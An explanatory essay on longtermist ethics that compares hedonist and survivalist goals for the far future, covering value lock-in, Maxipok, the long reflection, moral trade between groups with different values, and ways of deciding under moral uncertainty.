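Until now, rulers have died and their successors have disagreed with them. Advanced technology could end both sources of change. A government could have an AI enforce its constitution, store copies of the AI in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that the current version still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Rulers could also live forever as software, or design citizens who would never want to rebel. If star systems are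 easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely.

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. It could hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, it has about an 81% chance of ruling forever. If the chance stayed at 10% in every period, the regime would certainly lose power eventually.

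MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through something other than extinction or an AI takeover. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* is less sure that goals can be locked in. An AI would keep learning, and new evidence might change how it understands a word like "happiness" even if the wording of its goal stayed the same. Rational agents also sometimes choose at random, so over a long enough time chance could end the lock-in.

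#### When safety makes the future worse

"Maxipok" is Bostrom's rule that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, one that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that following this rule could do harm. Suppose terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Maxipok favours accepting the government, even though doing so would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%.

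Forethought says that Maxipok would be right if every future were either close to worthless or close to one very high value. One reason to expect this is that any decent civilisation might gradually discover what is good and pursue it. But an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Different groups could also divide up space, leaving some parts wonderful and others wasted.

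Several commenters on *Against Maxipok* defend a view closer to Bostrom's. One points out that he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The same commenter suspects that most harmful lock-ins would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. If so, putting survival first includes preventing them. But anyone who follows the rule still has to work out which lock-ins would be that bad, so work on survival can't be completely separate from work on the future's quality.

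Another commenter thinks that dividing space among very many groups would make survival more important. If two groups share the universe and each has a 50% chance of using its part well, the outcome could be all good, half good or all bad. With 10,000 groups, between 48% and 52% of the universe would almost always go to good uses. What happened to any one group would matter little, so the main task would be to survive until the division. This assumes that each group's outcome is independent of the others'. A set of ideas that spread to all the groups before they separated could still change the average.

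### Keeping the choice open

The best argument for putting survival first may be that it preserves our options. We don't know whether hedonists are right, and a civilisation that survives can find out more before it decides what to do with the galaxies. Extinction would end that chance, but so would surviving under a permanent dictator or with a goal that nobody can change.

MacAskill therefore wants humanity to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future would be. One version is the "long reflection", a period in which people who are safe from catastrophe work out what matters before doing anything irreversible. They could still be happy during this time. To keep options open until then, he suggests delaying claims on other star systems, giving new global institutions an expiry date and slowing the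 development of superintelligence.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the time. Suppose there are two possible goals for the universe, such as hedonium and rich human lives, and only one of them has any value. If we choose now, we have a 50% chance of being right. If we wait, we run a 5% risk of extinction but have an 80% chance of being right if we survive, for an overall chance of 76%. But if there is also a 40% chance that someone seizes control during the wait and pursues something worthless, the overall chance falls to about 46%, and choosing now is better.

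Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the US, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to choose them. A long reflection would need more agreement than survival does, because each country would have to trust the others not to claim the galaxies while it was still thinking.

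## Can both goals be served at once?

Waiting is one way to avoid choosing between survival and happiness. Another is to pursue both, perhaps in different places. The universe may be large enough that people with different goals needn't fight over the same galaxies.

### Hedonium around an island of minds

In the essay excerpted by Qualia Computing, David Pearce suggests filling the reachable universe with utilitronium, except for an "island (or archipelago)" of minds that live on gradients of bliss. He thinks most people who would refuse to become utilitronium themselves probably wouldn't mind if someone converted distant lifeless matter, such as a rock on the far side of the moon. He also thinks the minds on the island could look after the universe indefinitely, which utilitronium couldn't do.

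In a comment reproduced in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce considered which utilitarians might agree to a similar plan. Negative utilitarians could accept it as long as nobody created more experience below hedonic zero. Most preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy people's preferences, would be indifferent to a sea of hedonium outside the region where people live. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, might have a duty to create one. He added that it was absurd to propose a policy for whole galaxies in a blog post.

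But classical utilitarians also have a reason to want the island, because it could hold more hedonium. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a similar plan, in which a hundred billion galaxies become hedonium and humans and other animals keep the Milky Way. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this to hedonium everywhere, even if hedonism were true, and thought the preference was consistent with giving morality great weight. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Olle Häggström (2014) shares the preference but doubts that a hedonist could call it moral. He argues that the other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way, where 10^24 beings might thrive instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

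Häggström's objection works against a hedonist who gives away one galaxy when they could have them all, but not against a hedonist who can get the others only by agreeing to leave one alone.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives a more general argument for dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If these minds got 99.99% of everything and humans got 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider the split 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might consider it at least 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because even 0.01% of the wealth that digital minds made possible would be far more than humanity has now.

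Someone who wants every galaxy left untouched would reject all these plans, but someone who cares only about the survival of intelligence might accept them. That person would prefer Pearce's archipelago to his island, because a single disaster could destroy an island.

### Trading happiness for safety

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because people have different moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better as a result.

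Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to space, with a deal much like the one between humans and AIs mentioned earlier. A majority who wanted a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy.

Hedonists could make a similar deal with "survivalists", who care only that intelligence lasts. Suppose the survivalists want to build widely separated settlements, each of which uses 0.1% of all resources and has an independent 50% chance of lasting as long as they hope. Ten settlements would use 1% of the resources and give a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5^10) that at least one lasts. Using all the resources to build 1,000 settlements would raise that chance by less than 0.1 percentage points.

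The hedonists value an outcome in proportion to the resources it devotes to happiness. Without a deal, the two groups will fight, and each has a 50% chance of taking everything and leaving nothing for the other's goal. In the table, the hedonists' score is their percentage of the resources, and the survivalists' score is the percentage chance that intelligence lasts.

| Outcome | Hedonists | Survivalists |
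|---|---|---|
| Hedonists take everything | 100 | 0 |
| Survivalists take everything | 0 | Almost 100 |
| Average result of fighting | 50 | 50 |
| 99 to 1 split | 99 | 99.9 |

Many other splits would also be better for both sides than fighting. Economists often choose among them using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here it would give the survivalists nine settlements, or 0.9% of the resources.

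A weaker group would get less. If the hedonists had a 99.9% chance of winning, they would score 99.9 on average by fighting, so they would give up one settlement at most. The survivalists would then have only a 50% chance of success. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, accepts that such bargains favour the powerful and sees no way to avoid this.

The 99 to 1 split works because the survivalists are easy to satisfy. If they wanted as many intelligent minds as possible, happy or not, an equal split would give each side a score of 50, the same as the average result of fighting, and both sides would gain only by avoiding the damage of a war. Forethought thinks that groups whose goals always need more resources will rarely gain much from trade, unless they can find a "hybrid good" that suits both, such as minds that are blissful and wise. Minds on gradients of bliss might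 be one. If, for the same resources, they were 70% as happy as hedonium and 70% as numerous as unfeeling minds, each side would score 70. If both figures were 40%, the two sides would do better to divide the resources.

The split also depends on the survivalists' fear of losing. If each side already held half the galaxies securely, the survivalists would be almost certain to succeed and would have no reason to give up the other 49%. The hedonists would have to offer something else, such as isolated galaxies that are easier to defend.

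### How the deal could fail

#### Objecting to what happens elsewhere

Pearce's moon rock example assumes that people don't mind what others do far away. Suppose instead that the survivalists find hedonium repulsive, and lose ten points for every 1% of the resources that anyone turns into it. Fighting would now give them an average of −450, halfway between 100 if they win and −1,000 if they lose. They would refuse any deal that gave the hedonists more than 55% of the resources, because at 56% they would score 100 − 560 = −460.

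Some people won't accept any price for something they hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred thing for another.

A majority that disliked hedonium might ban it everywhere. Forethought compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority value highly. A ban on hedonium would deny the hedonists nearly everything they wanted, even if most who voted for it cared only slightly.

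#### Breaking promises

Once the hedonists had 99% of the resources, they might be strong enough to seize the last 1%. Ord points out that most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would think it wrong to keep an unenforceable bargain if breaking it did more good and didn't harm their reputation. Hedonistic utilitarians are consequentialists, and they could turn the last 1% into a great deal of hedonium. Häggström's objection would then apply, because the hedonists would no longer need anyone's agreement.

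One of Ord's remedies is for each side to put something valuable into escrow and lose it if they cheat. If the hedonists would lose 10% of the resources for seizing 1%, they should keep the deal as long as the chance of getting caught is above 10%. But whoever held the deposit would have to be strong enough to keep it. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break, which would solve this problem if both sides trusted the system that enforced them.

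Distance makes cheating harder to detect. Tomasik imagines a parliament at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. A message from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and so would the reply. Groups in distant galaxies could destroy any inspectors the parliament sent. He suggests settling the terms before anyone launches the first probes, and perhaps sending the same mixture of groups to every galaxy so that they can watch one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space, trading claims to places nobody has reached. Even with an early agreement, the groups' goals might change over billions of years.

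Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep an agreement protecting the human minority. They are less sure whether it is right to design minds to consent.

A deal could also reward one side for something it would have done anyway. The hedonists might have built a few settlements anyway to guard their hedonium, in which case the survivalists could give up part of their claim and get nothing new in return. Ord thinks contracts can't prevent this, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the deal.

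#### Making threats

The survivalists in this example don't care whether anyone suffers, which would make them dangerous to bargain with. They could threaten to use 0.1% of all resources to create minds in agony unless the hedonists gave them more. If agony counted 100 times as much as bliss from the same resources, carrying out the threat would lower the hedonists' score by ten points. The hedonists would be better off handing over anything less than 10% of the resources, although giving in might invite another threat.

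Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, 1% of all resources goes to carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad count equally, this lowers the value of the future by two percentage points. If bad counts 100 times as much, the 1% outweighs the other 99%, making the future worse than nothing.

Laws already forbid some threats, such as threats of violence, but it is hard to say exactly which ones they should cover. Bob can legally ask Alice for money by saying he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would upset her. The prospect of payment can also encourage people to do harm. Ord gives the example of a man who starts eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Similarly, a group that had never wanted to create suffering might start doing so because hedonists would pay it to stop.

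### Putting one goal first up to a point

A civilisation with a single government that wanted both survival and happiness wouldn't need to bargain. It could weight the two goals, as Goertzel did with happiness, growth and choice, or pursue one to a set level before considering the other. For example, it might first aim for a 99% chance of survival, or first raise happiness to 70 out of 100.

Both rules can lead to strange choices near the set level. In the table, expected happiness is the happiness score multiplied by the chance of survival.

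| Rule | Option the rule favours | Expected happiness | Other option | Expected happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival first, up to 99% | Raise survival from 98.9% to 99%, but cut happiness from 100 to 50 | 49.5 | Leave both alone | 98.9 |
| Survival first, up to 99% | Stay at 99% survival and 100 happiness | 99 | Raise survival to 99.9%, but cut happiness to 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Happiness first, up to 70 | Raise happiness from 69 to 70, with survival at 50% | 35 | Keep happiness at 69 and raise survival to 100% | 69 |
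| Happiness first, up to 70 | Keep happiness at 70 and raise survival from 99.9% to 99.91% | 69.9 | Keep survival at 99.9% and raise happiness to 100 | 99.9 |

In every row, the other option produces more expected happiness. In the second and third rows it also gives a better chance of survival, so neither a hedonist nor a survivalist would want to follow the rule.

A small change in the evidence could have large effects. Suppose a civilisation put reaching a 99% chance of survival ahead of happiness. If scientists lowered their estimate of that chance from 99.1% to 98.9%, it might have to close every concert hall until the estimate rose back to 99%. If 99% was impossible to reach, the halls would never reopen. The civilisation might then last a long time without anyone enjoying it, like the one in the earlier model that spent everything on safety.

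A gradual rule avoids these jumps by giving each goal less weight as it nears its target. A fixed level is easier to check, which is useful when people don't trust one another. It is also less arbitrary when the benefits of going further fall sharply. An eleventh settlement would raise the chance that intelligence lasts by only about 0.05 percentage points, so stopping at ten is reasonable unless another settlement would cost almost nothing.

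### Acting without knowing which goal is right

So far, the hedonists and survivalists have been sure of their goals. Someone who wasn't sure could treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The most popular approach of this kind is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by how strongly each moral theory supports it and weighting the scores by one's confidence in each theory.

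Suppose a planner is 99% confident that only the survival of intelligence matters and 1% confident in hedonism. The best future according to the survival theory scores 100 points, while the best according to hedonism scores 10 million, because so many blissful minds could exist.

| Option | Survival theory | Hedonism | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 0 | 10 million | 100,000 |
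| Settlements everywhere | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| 99 to 1 split | 99.9 | 9.9 million | 99,099 |

The planner should choose hedonium everywhere, despite being 99% sure that it is worthless. Turning the 1% of resources needed for settlements into hedonium would add 100,000 points if hedonism is true. Since hedonism has a 1% chance of being true, the expected gain is 1,000 points, while the settlements add only about 99. Hedonium everywhere would still be the better choice if the planner were only 0.2% confident in hedonism, and with higher stakes it could be better at a much lower confidence. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this problem, in which an unlikely theory determines the choice because its stakes are so high.

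The result depends on comparing points from different theories. If the best future under each theory counted as 100, the weighted averages would be 1 for hedonium everywhere, 99 for settlements everywhere and 99.9 for the split, so the planner would choose the split. But it isn't clear what would make either scale correct. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think this makes moral uncertainty unlike ordinary gambling, where a player can measure every outcome in dollars.

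The planner could instead act on whichever theory seems most likely. That would prevent fanaticism, but a planner 51% confident in one theory would ignore the other, however much was at stake.

#### A parliament of theories

Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates represent different moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a version that uses Nash bargaining. For the planner, it means choosing the option with the highest value of

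*G*ₛ^0.99 × *G*ₕ^0.01,

where *G*ₛ and *G*ₕ are the gains for the survival theory and hedonism compared with having no agreement, and the powers are the planner's confidence in each theory.

If each theory gets its worst outcome when there is no agreement, hedonium everywhere scores zero, because the survival theory gains nothing. Settlements everywhere also scores zero. The best split has 16 settlements and leaves 98.4% of the resources for hedonium, because the survival theory requires so few resources. Multiplying all of hedonism's points by a million wouldn't change the best split, because it would multiply every option's score by the same amount.

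However, it is unclear what "no agreement" should mean for theories held by one person. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to the person's confidence in that theory. This would strengthen the survival theory's position, and the best split would then have 23 settlements.

In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), each theory starts with a share of the resources equal to one's confidence in it. For the planner, the survival theory would start with 99% and hedonism with 1%. If the theories could trade only these resources, hedonism would have nothing to offer that the survival theory needed, so the planner would build 990 settlements, most of which would add almost nothing to the chance of survival.

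Dividing resources among theories in proportion to one's confidence in them also works badly when the theories have opposite aims. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is split evenly between total utilitarianism and the view that having children is wrong. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the donations cancel out. Under both theories, it would be better to buy mosquito nets to protect children from malaria. Delegates representing the two theories would agree on the nets if they could bargain, just as hedonists and survivalists might agree on minds that are both happy and able to defend themselves.

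Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining, although they find bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that an uncertain person should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better.
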